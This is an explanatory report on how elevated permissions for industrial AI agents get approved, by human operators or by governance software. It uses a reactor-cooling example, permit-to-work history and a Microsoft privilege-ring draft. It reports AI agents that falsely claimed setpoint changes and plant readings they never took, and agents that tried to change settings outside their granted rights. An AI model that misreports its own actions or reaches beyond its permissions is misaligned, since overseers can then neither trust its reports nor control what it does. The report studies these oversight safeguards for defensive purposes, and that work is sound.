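# Human or automated approval when industrial AI agents ask for elevated permissions

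## What an elevation request is and who can decide it

An industrial agent is an AI system that independently chooses and carries out steps using a plant's software and equipment. Companies and research institutes have begun to run these agents in control rooms and on test plants, where they read sensor data, diagnose faults and sometimes change how the equipment operates. An agent normally starts with narrow rights. To do more, it needs an elevated permission, which is an additional right granted for a limited time and purpose. It asks for one by filing an elevation request that names the target, the action, the duration and the reason.

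The approver is the person or software that decides the request. It can be the human operator on shift or a governance extension, which is software added to the agent platform that grants or refuses requests by predefined criteria. These criteria are the written conditions a request must meet to be granted without a person deciding. A plant can also divide requests between the two by risk, or never elevate its agents at all.

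### The plant beneath the agent

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, starts with the control loop. A sensor measures a value such as temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the setpoint, and commands an actuator, such as a valve or motor, to close the gap. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that directly controls equipment. Loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes, while operators watch on screens and step in to change a setpoint or parameter.

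Engineers usually sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue Model, which runs from the machinery at the bottom to the company's office network at the top. The outline below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) issued with partner agencies in December 2025.

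| Level | What sits there | Typical role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory control software, operator screens | Predictive models that flag early signs of trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
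| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Large language models and agents that improve workflows |

A large language model (LLM) is the kind of model behind chatbots and most current agents. In this scheme it belongs with the business software, so an LLM agent that asks to move a valve is asking for access to equipment several levels below its own.

A safety instrumented system is separate from the ordinary controls and automatically brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a set limit. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes trips, which act once the process leaves its safe range, for instance by isolating part of the plant, from interlocks, which block commands that could start a hazard, whether from an operator or the control system. HSE wants this protection to be sufficiently independent of the ordinary controls, because a fault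 common to both would disable the protection when the plant needed it.

### What agents do in plants now

The petrochemical company Borouge has tried agents in a working control room at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. The supplier, Honeywell (2026), says its platform, Experion Cognition, makes both recommendations and automated decisions. In several pilots, the platform predicted trouble an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Borouge announced the end of the proof of concept in January 2026, after trials in 2025, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). These accounts come from the supplier and the customer, and Honeywell's announcement doesn't specify which automated decisions need an operator's consent.

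Research prototypes reveal more about the edge of an agent's rights. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let LLM agents change setpoints on a low-humidity air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. It is a test facility, but it has commercial equipment, a PLC and daily users. Each run allowed one setpoint. The agent received a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and had to learn from refusals which setpoint it could use. Every command passed through a fixed layer of code with four checks:

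- whether the setpoint was on the run's list;
- whether the value was in range;
- whether a person had recently written to the plant;
- whether the change respected limits on step size, cumulative change and waiting time.

The agents brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of those named a setpoint outside the run's list, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one took too large a step. The refusal rate would presumably have been lower if the researchers had told the agents their limits. Eleven of the 15 off-list commands targeted the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own operating knowledge, should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint. An agent that understands a plant well will therefore try to change settings it has no right to change, because its rights don't extend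 to all the connected equipment.

Kersting and Benndorf, at a Fraunhofer institute in Lemgo, Germany, built an agent that programs industrial controllers (PLCs) and described it in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026). The agent has four levels of access: advice, code generation, compilation and deployment to the controller. The engineer triggers each compilation and confirms each deployment. Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the agent on a small plant that sorts metal discs by colour but had not yet evaluated it quantitatively.

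Live tests of this kind are new. The framework in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) tracked a single setpoint and recovered from faults defined abstractly rather than from real plant data or alarm sequences. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, connected agents to production equipment through digital twins (software representations of the machinery) and found that safety-critical conditions still needed human intervention.

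### Why agents start with few rights

Xia distinguishes automatons, which follow predefined logic in a predictable setting, from autonomous systems, which interpret their situation and adjust their behaviour while running. Engineers can test an automaton's logic against the situations they designed it for, but they cannot list in advance everything an autonomous agent might try, so they limit what it can do.

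Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should hold only the rights its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of setting rights task by task to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies used the coarser method of tying rights to job roles, since nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. But an agent's task arrives as text that a computer can read, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned. This helps security because nobody can misuse a credential that the system never issued, however capable the agent becomes.

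Ordinary computers have long supported temporary elevation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares elevation for agents to sudo, a Unix command that gives a user wider rights for a single task, and judges that current agents offer only limited privilege management. Plants have a cruder control in the keys of PLCs and safety systems, which NIST recommends leaving in the "Run" position except during programming. Where the key is a physical switch, an approver at a screen cannot let an agent reload the controller's code, because someone has to turn the key by hand.

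*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that broad permissions expose authority an agent does not need, while narrow ones produce more approval requests. It proposes that an agent start from a small baseline and acquire more permissions within bounds the owner defines. Each addition has a cost, which rises with the power of the right, its closeness to mandatory safety limits and repeated requests. The agent's planning component can take this cost into account by favouring a less privileged route or giving back authority it no longer needs.

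### One request from start to finish

In an illustrative case, a batch reactor, which makes one load of product at a time, needs cooling because its reaction gives off heat. It is night and one operator is on shift. The reactor is at 83 °C and rising by 0.8 °C a minute, and at 95 °C the safety instrumented system trips it automatically. At a constant rate, that leaves 15 minutes, though a real reaction of this kind tends to speed up as it warms, which would leave less. An industrial agent monitoring the reactor can read its data but cannot write to any of the equipment.

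The agent calculates that more cooling would stop the temperature rise, but it doesn't have permission to open the cooling valve. It files an elevation request for 15 minutes of write access to the valve, giving the temperature trend as the reason.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes five checks for the approver's decision: whether the chain of delegation behind the agent is valid, whether the operation falls within the agent's scope, whether the requested values satisfy policy, whether the timing permits the action, and whether the request's provenance is good enough. For the reactor, that means asking whether the plant assigned this agent to this vessel, whether the agent may ask for this valve at all, and whether the 83 °C comes from a trustworthy sensor. A governance extension would run such checks in code, while the operator would more likely glance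 at the trend on the screen and think about what else is happening in the plant.

If the request is approved, the platform grants the permission. *Authorization Architectures* separates the agent's basic identity from its authority to act. Proving its identity only allows the agent to make a request. It receives authority after the request is evaluated, and only for the purpose of that request.

Then the agent opens the valve, watches the temperature and adjusts. If the decision took five minutes, the reactor would have reached 87 °C with ten minutes left before the trip, and a 15-minute permission would expire five minutes after the trip had been due. When the permission expires, the valve stays where the agent left it. The title of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes this problem. In the Korean experiment, the test program restored the original setpoint after every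 run and read it back to confirm.

Finally, a request needs a record of who asked, who decided, on what grounds, and what the equipment did next. The agent's own account is not reliable enough for this. In at least four of their 14 runs, Joo and Kim found that agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes during 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it issued no commands, and for four of them it gave values supposedly read back from the plant. Joo and Kim therefore treat the safety layer's log as the record.

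### Approving an action, a permission or the criteria

People use the word "approval" for three different decisions, and arguments about who should approve often slide from one to another.

Approving an action means consenting to one particular step with known values, such as immediately opening a valve from 40 to 60 per cent. The engineer in Kersting and Benndorf's system does this when confirming that a given program should go to the controller. The engineer can inspect the program first, but may still misjudge it.

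Approving a permission means consenting to a class of steps before the agent has chosen them. Granting the reactor request would give the agent fifteen minutes of write access, during which it could move the valve once or fifty times, and close it as well as open it. An approver can narrow the grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that access last only as long as the task and be limited to specified operations, not just to a specified tool. For the reactor, the grant might let the agent open the valve further but never close it below its present position.

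Before any request exists, engineers approve the criteria under which software may grant one, and their approval covers every request that meets those criteria. Joo and Kim's test worked roughly this way. The researchers fixed the permitted setpoint and its limits, and code applied them to all 61 commands, but the code could only accept or refuse, and the agents had no way to ask for more permission. *Intelligent AI Delegation* favours writing permission rules as code so that an organisation can audit them, track versions and verify them mathematically before use.

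A plant with a software approver therefore still relies on human judgement, exercised earlier and in general terms. Similarly, an operator who grants 15 minutes of write access does not approve each movement of the valve. Comparing a person who approves single actions with software that grants whole permissions changes both the approver and the scope of approval, so any difference in the results could come from either.

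### What "governance extension" refers to

"Governance extension" is a descriptive term for a wide range of software, not the name of one product or standard. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use "harness" in *Externalization in LLM Agents* for the software that surrounds a model and runs its steps, including approval gates, permissions and policy. A governance extension is part of the harness in this sense. It may apply fixed rules or consult a reviewer model, an AI model that judges requests case by case.

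A design decision accepted for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit in September 2026, and listed among the references of *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls for an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol". In ordinary security usage, "action-bound" means that an approval covers only the action it was given for, and "fail-closed" means that nothing proceeds if the approval process breaks down. *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) treats governance as a pattern that many systems could adopt. In this pattern, tokens stand for permissions, obligations and prohibitions, participants can pass them on with a traceable history, and people fill roles such as decision approver. The paper's worked case matches patients to clinical trials, which is very different from controlling industrial equipment such as a cooling valve.

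### What an independent safety system changes

If nobody answers the reactor request, the agent doesn't get the right, and the safety instrumented system trips the reactor at 95 °C. The plant probably loses the batch and some hours of production, and nobody is hurt. The delay costs money, which the plant can weigh against the risk of approving carelessly. Without an independent trip, the same 15 minutes could be all the time the night shift had to prevent a runaway reaction.

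The trip also limits the damage from a bad approval, since it acts at 95 °C even if the agent has closed the valve by mistake. But NIST describes the safety instrumented system as a defence against events identified beforehand. A high-temperature trip won't stop an agent from ruining the batch by overcooling it.

Relying on the trip also adds risk. HSE counts a protective system as "low demand" when the plant needs it no more than once a year, and cautions that failures in the ordinary controls can increase both the number of demands and the overall chance that protection fails. If slow or careless approvals let the reactor reach its trip point every month, they use up a safety margin the designers relied on.

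Requests to change the safety system itself, for example to bypass an interlock or raise the trip point from 95 to 98 °C, are more serious because there may be no further safeguard if the approver gets it wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. People are fallible too. According to HSE, designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system has a one-in-ten chance of failing to take the correct action on demand, or one in a hundred at best. These figures describe operators responding to a hazard, so they apply only loosely to people reviewing software requests, but they suggest why a plant should not rely on one person's decision as its last defence.

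It is not always obvious which requests affect the safety system. Some modern plants use integrated control and safety systems, and NIST explains that the two can communicate and may even share a device. A request that names only a control function could therefore affect the safety system, so the approver needs to know how the plant is connected before assuming that a delay would only cost money.

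## The case for a human operator approving each request

An elevation request contains only what the agent knows, and the operator on shift often knows more. On the night of the reactor request, a contractor may be working on the cooling-water pipes, where a sudden rise in flow could hurt someone. The temperature gauge may have read 3 °C high since its last calibration. In that case the reactor is really at 80 °C and would take about 19 minutes to reach 95 °C, not 15. Or the day shift may be trying a recipe that is meant to run hot.

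Engineers could turn any one of these facts into a criterion for automated approval. For example, they could connect the governance extension to the plant's maintenance records and have it refuse requests that affect equipment someone is working on. But someone has to think of each criterion first and keep its data current, so the case for a human approver rests on the facts that nobody thought to write down.

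In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make a general version of this argument. Some decisions depend on context that the instructions don't contain, and a more capable model can't supply information it never received. Text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate a second LLM used to check it. Of the 21 agent products they surveyed, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, 15 asked the user to approve individual operations while the agent ran. None relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent.

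The surveyed products are not plant systems, and a feature can be common without working well. Wang and colleagues complain that users turn into "OK-button machines". Their survey also partly supports automated approval, since 14 of the 21 products let users write policies in advance, and their example of a clearly expressed intention is a file-access rule that software can check. People have to supply the intent, but not necessarily one request at a time.

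The stronger reason for deciding case by case is that a request can satisfy every rule and still be a bad idea. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents controls for agents that manage cloud clusters, which are groups of servers running a company's applications. The design relies heavily on automated policy, yet the paper concedes that policy can only forbid arguments already known to be bad. It can't determine whether a permitted restart is wise. Human approval moves that judgement to a person, but causes delay and fatigue. At the reactor, an operator might refuse a valid request because the same valve stuck last week.

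Supervisors can also question an operator afterwards. They can ask what was on the screen, whether the contractor's work came to mind and why the operator didn't wait, and the answers may reveal a confusing display or a poor procedure. The log of a governance extension records which criteria a request met, but it won't reveal what the people who wrote them overlooked. (The law on who must oversee an agent is a separate matter.)

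Finally, operators who make decisions stay in practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills a plant needs when the AI fails, and they list preserving those skills as a benefit of human oversight. Just pressing "approve" does little to prepare operators for an emergency, so the benefit depends on their checking the agent's claim, for instance against another sensor. The agencies recommend this kind of check as part of training.

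### What government agencies recommend

Two sets of joint government guidance, both voluntary, are directly relevant to human approval. In their December 2025 guidance on OT, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners tell operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and the delays that AI can introduce. They want operators and engineers involved in decisions, especially those about critical operations.

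How to involve human operators depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, the plant can put these through its existing change management process, in which engineers review proposed modifications. If it updates control logic, the agencies suggest adding points where a person intervenes, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it.

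The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm. They object to LLMs making safety decisions because these models can generate plausible but false data. This objection would apply to a reviewer model deciding whether an agent may bypass an interlock, but not to all automation, since safety instrumented systems have long acted without human approval.

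The agencies also want plants to be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so when the AI's performance drops. For elevation requests, this means a refusal should leave the ordinary control loop running as before.

ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together, covers agents in ordinary IT systems and points readers to the OT guidance for industrial settings. It is more specific about approval:

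- System designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never the agent.
- Agents don't carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. The agencies' examples of costly errors include system resets and the deletion of critical records.
- A request to delete logs waits in quarantine until a person has reviewed it.
- In uncertain situations, agents stop and escalate to a human reviewer by default.

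Requiring a person to approve every request is stricter than what the agencies propose in their May 2026 guidance. They suggest that agreement among several agents is enough for moderate-stakes actions, and that high-stakes actions need a human's approval as well. Alongside any human approval, they want software to verify identity and authorisation at each request, partly because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision that the system never rechecks.

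Supporters of the stricter rule can reply that a plant is different because nearly every elevation request there would count as high-impact. If engineers have set the agent's normal rights sensibly, it can already read data and draft reports, so it would mostly need elevation to write to equipment. This argument is plausible for a reactor, but much less so for something like the Korean test plant, where agents issued 61 small setpoint commands in 14 runs. Anyone citing the May 2026 guidance in favour of elevation also faces a harder problem. The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out controlling a reactor's cooling.

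### Permits to work

Plants used human authorisation for hazardous jobs long before AI agents existed. A permit to work is a written authorisation for a particular job, such as welding near flammable gas or entering a tank, and sets out the hazards and precautions. The form in *Permits To Work in Isolation*, guidance from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, has 13 parts, including separate signatures for the main stages. The last column of the table below suggests an equivalent for an agent.

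| Stage | What people confirm by signing | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A responsible person confirms the precautions and sets a time limit | The operator approves a specific action with an expiry time |
| Acceptance | The person taking on the job confirms that they understand the work and its hazards | None, since an agent can't take responsibility |
| Shift handover | The plant is still safe to work on, and the new team knows the job's status | The incoming operator renews the approval, or it lapses |
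| Hand-back | The work is complete, and operations staff have the plant back | The operator checks the valve's position and the temperature |
| Cancellation | Staff have tested the work and returned the plant to service | The platform withdraws the permission and closes the record |

The person who issues a permit must be competent and must not be doing the work, and HSENI adds that nobody should issue a permit to themselves. This rules out an agent approving its own request, and also an operator approving a request that they prompted. If the night operator told the agent to increase cooling and then approved its request, the operator would in effect be issuing the permit to themselves. In the reactor case, the agent raised the problem itself, so the operator can still give an independent view.

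Permits don't last long. Barrett and Scott's *Permits Around the World* used insurance surveys to review permit systems at about 90 oil, gas and petrochemical sites in 2012. Most permits were valid for one shift to one week, and staff normally had to revalidate them every shift or every day. For high-risk work, *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, gives as an example a limit of 12 hours or the end of the shift, whichever the site applies. TWI, a British engineering research organisation, says the issuer must cancel a permit if the method of working changes, even if time remains.

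Handing a permit back matters as much as issuing it. At one site in Barrett and Scott's survey, maintenance staff handed back a pump with a drain hose still attached and the drain valve open. When operators refilled the pump, hydrocarbons escaped near a team at work. An agent's permission can also be closed on paper while a valve is still in the wrong position.

### Piper Alpha

The best-known permit failure happened on 6 July 1988 on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Maintenance staff had removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework and put a metal cover over the opening. They hadn't refitted the valve by the end of the shift. The valve work and the pump's planned maintenance had separate permits. When the platform's other pump failed that evening, the night crew started the first one, knowing about its maintenance permit but not the valve's. Hydrocarbons leaked from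 the cover and ignited, and 167 people died.

According to *10 Types of Permit to Work Systems With Examples* on HSE Blog, a safety website unconnected with the regulator HSE, no mechanism linked the two permits, and the shift handover didn't mention the missing valve. In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry identified the breakdown of the permit system as a direct cause. The government then moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, and regulations in 1992 required each installation's operator to submit a safety case, a documented argument that it has the major hazards under control.

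Advice on permits now reflects the accident. In *Why are permit to work systems important?*, HSE tells plants to link related permits, consider simultaneous tasks and display permits together so that staff can see what is out of service. The IChemE Safety Centre includes a check for conflicting work in its outline of a permit's life cycle. Nearly 25 years after the accident, however, Barrett and Scott found that the industry had still not applied several of the accident's main lessons everywhere.

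People had authorised both jobs on Piper Alpha, and each permit made sense by itself, but the night crew missed the connection between them. An operator who approves an agent's requests one by one can make the same mistake if the screen shows only the current request. The screen should also show open permits and any other permissions in force on connected equipment. Software is well suited to finding these connections, so even a plant that requires human approval has good reason to automate the search.

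### Bypassing a safety function

Plants sometimes have to switch off a trip, for instance to test a sensor or start up a process whose readings are not yet in their normal range. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires written procedures for such a bypass, as well as other measures to limit the risk while the protection is off.

Barrett and Scott describe how site practice developed. In the 1980s and 1990s, technicians commonly bypassed shutdown logic with short lengths of bare-ended wire. Some sites had key switches for the purpose but little control over who used them. By the late 1990s, many sites kept a register of bypasses, separate from the shift log. By 2012, it was increasingly common for a senior person to sign a form for each bypass. If a bypass ran beyond a fixed period, the site had to review it in detail and perhaps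 add safeguards.

The night operator at the reactor could therefore approve more cooling, but under such a procedure probably could not approve disabling the 95 °C trip. Disabling it would require a senior signature, an entry in the register, an end time and a substitute for the trip, such as a second person who watches an independent gauge and can shut the reactor down.

These precedents show that industry expects a named person to authorise dangerous work, but they are weaker evidence that the person will examine it properly. Barrett and Scott saw signs of a "tick box mentality", and at some sites the only precaution on every permit was to "work safely". One company was proud of the number of permit audits it had done, although a high proportion of its permits contained defects. HSE warns that permits can pile up at the start of a shift and recommends more authorisers at busy times. It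 also stresses that issuing a permit does not in itself make a job safe.

Staff prepare most permits before the job begins and can visit the site first. This is a good model for an agent's request to reload a controller's code next Tuesday. It fits the reactor less well, because the operator has only minutes to decide and may not be able to leave the control room.

### Tying an approval to one action

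An operator's careful decision is of little use if the agent can then do something other than what was approved. Podala Narasimha and Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe ways to tie an approval to a single call, meaning one command with all its values filled in. Their designs could be combined and applied to a plant.

1. The agent submits a call to a gateway, the software through which all its commands must pass. The gateway holds the call.
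2. The gateway shows the operator who is asking, why, and the exact arguments. For a valve, these are its identity and the new position, not a summary such as "increase cooling".
3. The operator also sees a preview of what will change.
4. The gateway computes a hash of the command and its arguments. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing even one digit of the data produces a different code.
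5. The operator approves under their own name. The approval contains the hash and an expiry time.
6. Before sending the command, the gateway recalculates the hash, compares it with the approved one and checks the time. It marks the approval as used and only then sends the command to the equipment.

If the operator approves a valve position of 60 per cent and the agent submits 70, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the call. Similarly, under TWI's rule, a permit ends when the method of working changes.

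Shivakumar and colleagues built a check that uses up an approval before the command runs. Their example is an agent that may email a report once. The system rejects an edited report sent under the old approval. It also rejects a second attempt, because the first uses up the approval even if it fails. A regenerated report is rejected even if it is identical, because the approval covers only the version the reviewer saw.

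Requiring an operator to approve each attempt is inconvenient for email but sensible for a plant. If the network drops just after the gateway sends a command, nobody knows whether the valve moved. Repeating a command to open the valve to 60 per cent does no harm, but repeating a command to open it by 20 percentage points would take it from 60 to 80 per cent if the first command had worked. The operator should see the valve's actual position before approving another attempt.

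The preview is harder to provide in a plant than in the cloud. Cloud software can often do a dry run, which works out a command's effect without carrying it out, and show the changes line by line. In a plant, the gateway can show exactly how the valve's position will change, but a chemical reaction can't be dry-run, so the effect on temperature has to come from a model of the reactor, which may be wrong. The screen should label the predicted temperature effect as an estimate.

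The state of the plant may change after the operator approves a command, and a hash of the command doesn't cover that state. For example, the operator may approve a command when the temperature is 83 °C, and someone may move the valve by hand before the command arrives. A short expiry on the approval reduces this risk, and the gateway can also cancel the approval if the valve has moved or the temperature has left a stated range. In Podala Narasimha's design, the cluster's own control software checks each command again after the gateway passes it. Many older industrial controllers accept commands without checking who sent them, so the gateway's check may be the only one in a plant. Engineers must then make sure the agent has no other route to the equipment.

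The record of who approved a request needs protection too, especially where several people share a control-room login. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft internet specification, proposes that approvers digitally sign the exact authorisation, which they can do only after the system has verified their identity. Someone outside the plant could then check the approval without relying on the plant's own software.

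All this establishes who approved which command, but not whether the decision was good, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge about their own system. People who review many requests miss dangerous ones. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the cloud design works.

### What the reactor operator should see

To get approval for a single call, the agent has to request one particular valve movement instead of 15 minutes of write access. The operator might then see a screen like the following, in which the equipment numbers and the model's estimate are invented.

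| On the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Requested by | Monitoring agent assigned to reactor 2 |
| Action | Open cooling valve CV-201 from 40 to 60 per cent, once |
| Agent's reason | Temperature is rising by 0.8 °C a minute; more cooling should stop it |
| Readings direct from the plant | Control sensor 83.0 °C; trip sensor 82.7 °C; valve at 40 per cent |
| Expected effect | Temperature levels off near 86 °C in about 8 minutes (model estimate) |
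| If nothing changes | Trip at 95 °C in about 15 minutes, sooner if the reaction speeds up; batch probably lost |
| Safety functions | No change; the 95 °C trip remains active |
| Connected work | Contractor on the cooling-water return line, permit open until 06:00 |
| Limits of the approval | One use within 2 minutes; void if anyone moves the valve first |
| Decision | Approve, refuse or take manual control, confirmed with the operator's own PIN |

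The approval screen shows the agent's reason separately from the plant's readings because the agent may be wrong or compromised. Podala Narasimha notes that an agent under an attacker's influence can still write misleading summaries, and Joo and Kim's agents reported readings they had never taken. If the screen shows two sensors, the operator can also spot a gauge that reads too high.

The line about the contractor applies the lesson of Piper Alpha. An operator who sees it can phone the contractor and may learn that the return line is shut, so opening the valve would add no cooling. The operator should then refuse the request and deal with the reactor another way. A governance extension with access to the permit records could also refuse, but it couldn't phone the contractor or choose what to do next. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which letting agents ask people for clarification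 improved task success by up to 74 per cent. This supports letting operators reply with a question or a correction as well as a yes or no.

Once the valve has moved, the screen should show its new position and the temperature trend. To open the valve further, from 60 to 65 per cent, the agent has to ask again, so three adjustments interrupt the operator three times, possibly while they are answering alarms elsewhere. The plant could instead let the operator approve a range, such as any opening between 40 and 70 per cent for the next 15 minutes. This would reduce interruptions but give the operator less control over each movement.

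## The case for software approving requests against predefined criteria

An operator who lets an agent move a cooling valve anywhere between 40 and 70 per cent for 15 minutes has set a rule that software could apply. Engineers could write the same rule months earlier, with the design documents at hand and time to discuss whether 70 per cent is too high.

Engineers can also test written criteria against past records before relying on them, but they can't test an operator's future decisions this way. For example, they could replay a year of reactor records and compare what the criteria would have allowed with what the operators did. Each disagreement points to a mistake in the criteria or in past practice.

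Software applies the criteria the same way at any hour, whether or not a supervisor is present. It doesn't tire, so the fortieth request of the night gets the same checks as the first. A mistaken criterion will produce the same wrong answer every time, but correcting it once fixes the problem for every shift.

Narrow permissions also become practical when each decision takes little effort. Software can check every valve movement without interrupting anyone, as the safety layer in Joo and Kim's experiment did with the agents' commands. Approving one action at a time, the strictest kind of approval, may therefore be easier to sustain with software than with a person.

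Finally, it is hard to manipulate a fixed rule with a persuasive argument. If an attacker has tampered with an agent's inputs, the agent may give a convincing reason for a harmful request. An operator will read that reason, but it has no effect on a rule that uses only data about the valve, the limits and the sensors. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) relies on this property to defend against planted instructions. If those instructions lead the agent to attempt an action it lacks the authority to take, the software blocks the action, however persuasive the text is.

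### Permissives and interlocks

Plants have trusted automatic checks for decades. A permissive is a condition that must hold before the control system accepts a command. For example, the control system may block a compressor from starting until its lubricating oil reaches the right pressure. Few operators would want to replace this check with a colleague who reads the gauge and decides each time. Interlocks can block even an operator's commands, so plants already let automatic systems override people in some matters.

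Criteria for elevation requests can work the same way. Engineers choose a measurable condition, connect it to a command, test it and control any changes to it. But a permissive usually guards one command on one machine, whereas an agent may ask for something nobody expected. A permissive can also only block a command. Once the oil pressure is high enough, the compressor can start, but an operator or a tested control sequence still has to give the start command. A governance extension grants permission to an agent that is already trying to act, so meeting the criteria is enough for the action to go ahead.

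Automated batch sequences are a closer precedent, because they open valves when set conditions are met. However, engineers have written out and tested every step in these sequences. Existing practice therefore supports software approval most strongly where the criteria apply to a specific command and depend on measured conditions.

### Microsoft's four privilege rings

Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026) sets out a complete procedure for deciding elevation requests. It is a draft specification, dated 17 May, in the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft wrote it for agents that work with files and online services, not industrial equipment, but its rules are explicit enough to apply to the reactor by hand.

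The design uses privilege rings adapted from operating systems, where they keep ordinary programs away from the core of the computer. Lower-numbered rings grant more access.

| Ring | Actions at this level | Trust score for normal assignment | Trust score for temporary elevation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Root | Configuring the control software itself, imposing penalties | Never by score | Never |
| 1, Privileged | Changes that cannot be undone | Above 0.95, plus consensus | At least 0.85, plus an attestation |
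| 2, Standard | Reversible changes | Above 0.60 | At least 0.50 |
| 3, Sandbox | Reading and research | Any score, or none | Not applicable |

The trust score runs from 0 to 1 and, according to Microsoft's toolkit tutorial *Execution Sandboxing*, combines trust, reputation and behavioural signals. Elevation requires a lower score than normal assignment, so elevation to Ring 2 mainly serves agents that fall just short of normal assignment, with scores between 0.50 and 0.60.

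Each action also needs a ring. Someone describes the action in advance, and the software then applies four rules in order:

1. An administrative action needs Ring 0.
2. An irreversible action needs Ring 1, unless it only reads data.
3. A read-only action needs Ring 3.
4. Any other action needs Ring 2.

The description rates reversibility as full, partial or none. A partly reversible action falls under the last rule and needs only Ring 2, just like a fully reversible one. Microsoft gives partial reversibility a default risk weight of 0.65, compared with 0.2 for full and 0.95 for none, but the ring rules don't use these weights. Whoever describes the action therefore largely determines whether it is approved before any agent asks.

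### How the software decides

An elevation request in Microsoft's draft has eight fields: the agent's identity, the session, the current ring, the requested ring, the duration, an attestation, the reason and the trust score. It names no equipment and no action. The software refuses the request on any of five grounds:

- the agent already has the requested ring or a more powerful one;
- the request is for Ring 0;
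- the agent already has an active elevation in the same session;
- the trust score is missing or too low;
- the request is for Ring 1 and has no attestation.

The draft reserves two more grounds for refusal for future use, one for expired time limits and one for the free edition of the software. If none of the grounds applies, the agent gets the ring. The permission lasts 300 seconds by default and 3,600 at most. If an agent asks for two hours, the software grants one hour rather than refusing the request. If a check breaks down, the software refuses the request.

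The ban on Ring 0 applies to every agent, whatever its score. Ring 0 controls the hypervisor, the software that supervises the agents, so an agent with access might be able to change its own limits. A human site reliability engineer (SRE), who keeps IT services running, must attest to any Ring 0 operation through a separate channel. A plant could adopt a similar ban for requests to edit the approval criteria or bypass the reactor's 95 °C trip.

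Microsoft marks the trust thresholds and time limits as defaults, so a plant could choose stricter ones. The ring rules and the grounds for denial are part of the specification itself.

### Who can give the attestation

For Ring 1, the person or agent who signs the attestation may be the real approver. The draft calls it a "sponsor attestation" but doesn't define a sponsor, and Microsoft's other documents don't settle whether the sponsor is a person or an agent. In the tutorial's example, an agent requests permission to deploy a software release, and the attestation is a signed approval token from an SRE, which suggests the sponsor is a person.

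Microsoft's product description page, *Agent Hypervisor*, refers more vaguely to signed proof from an "authorizer". The only sponsors it describes are high-trust agents, which stake their reputation on low-trust ones. Both agents are penalized if the low-trust one misbehaves. The technology site Cloud Wars, however, mentions human sponsors in the part of the toolkit that manages agents' identities.

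A plant would have to make its own rule about whether a human must sign or another agent may. If a human must sign, the scheme automates approval only for reversible actions and sends irreversible ones to a person. If another agent may sign, an irreversible action can go ahead without anyone seeing the request. The draft also provides only for refusal when the attestation is missing, with no procedure for checking the signature or whether the signer examined the request.

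Few people can try this yet, because the public preview refuses every elevation request and Microsoft offers working elevation only in its Enterprise Edition. The company reports that the package passes 644 tests, but tests of this kind check whether code behaves as designed, so they don't show that it would make good decisions in a plant.

### The reactor request at a trust score of 0.55

Suppose the agent watching the reactor has a trust score of 0.55. That score puts it in Ring 3, where it can read the temperature but cannot move the valve. Its request for 15 minutes of elevated access is within the time limit. The outcome depends on how an engineer labelled the valve command.

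| Step | Valve move labelled reversible | Valve move labelled irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Ring needed | 2 | 1 |
| Trust score needed | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Attestation | Not needed | Needed |
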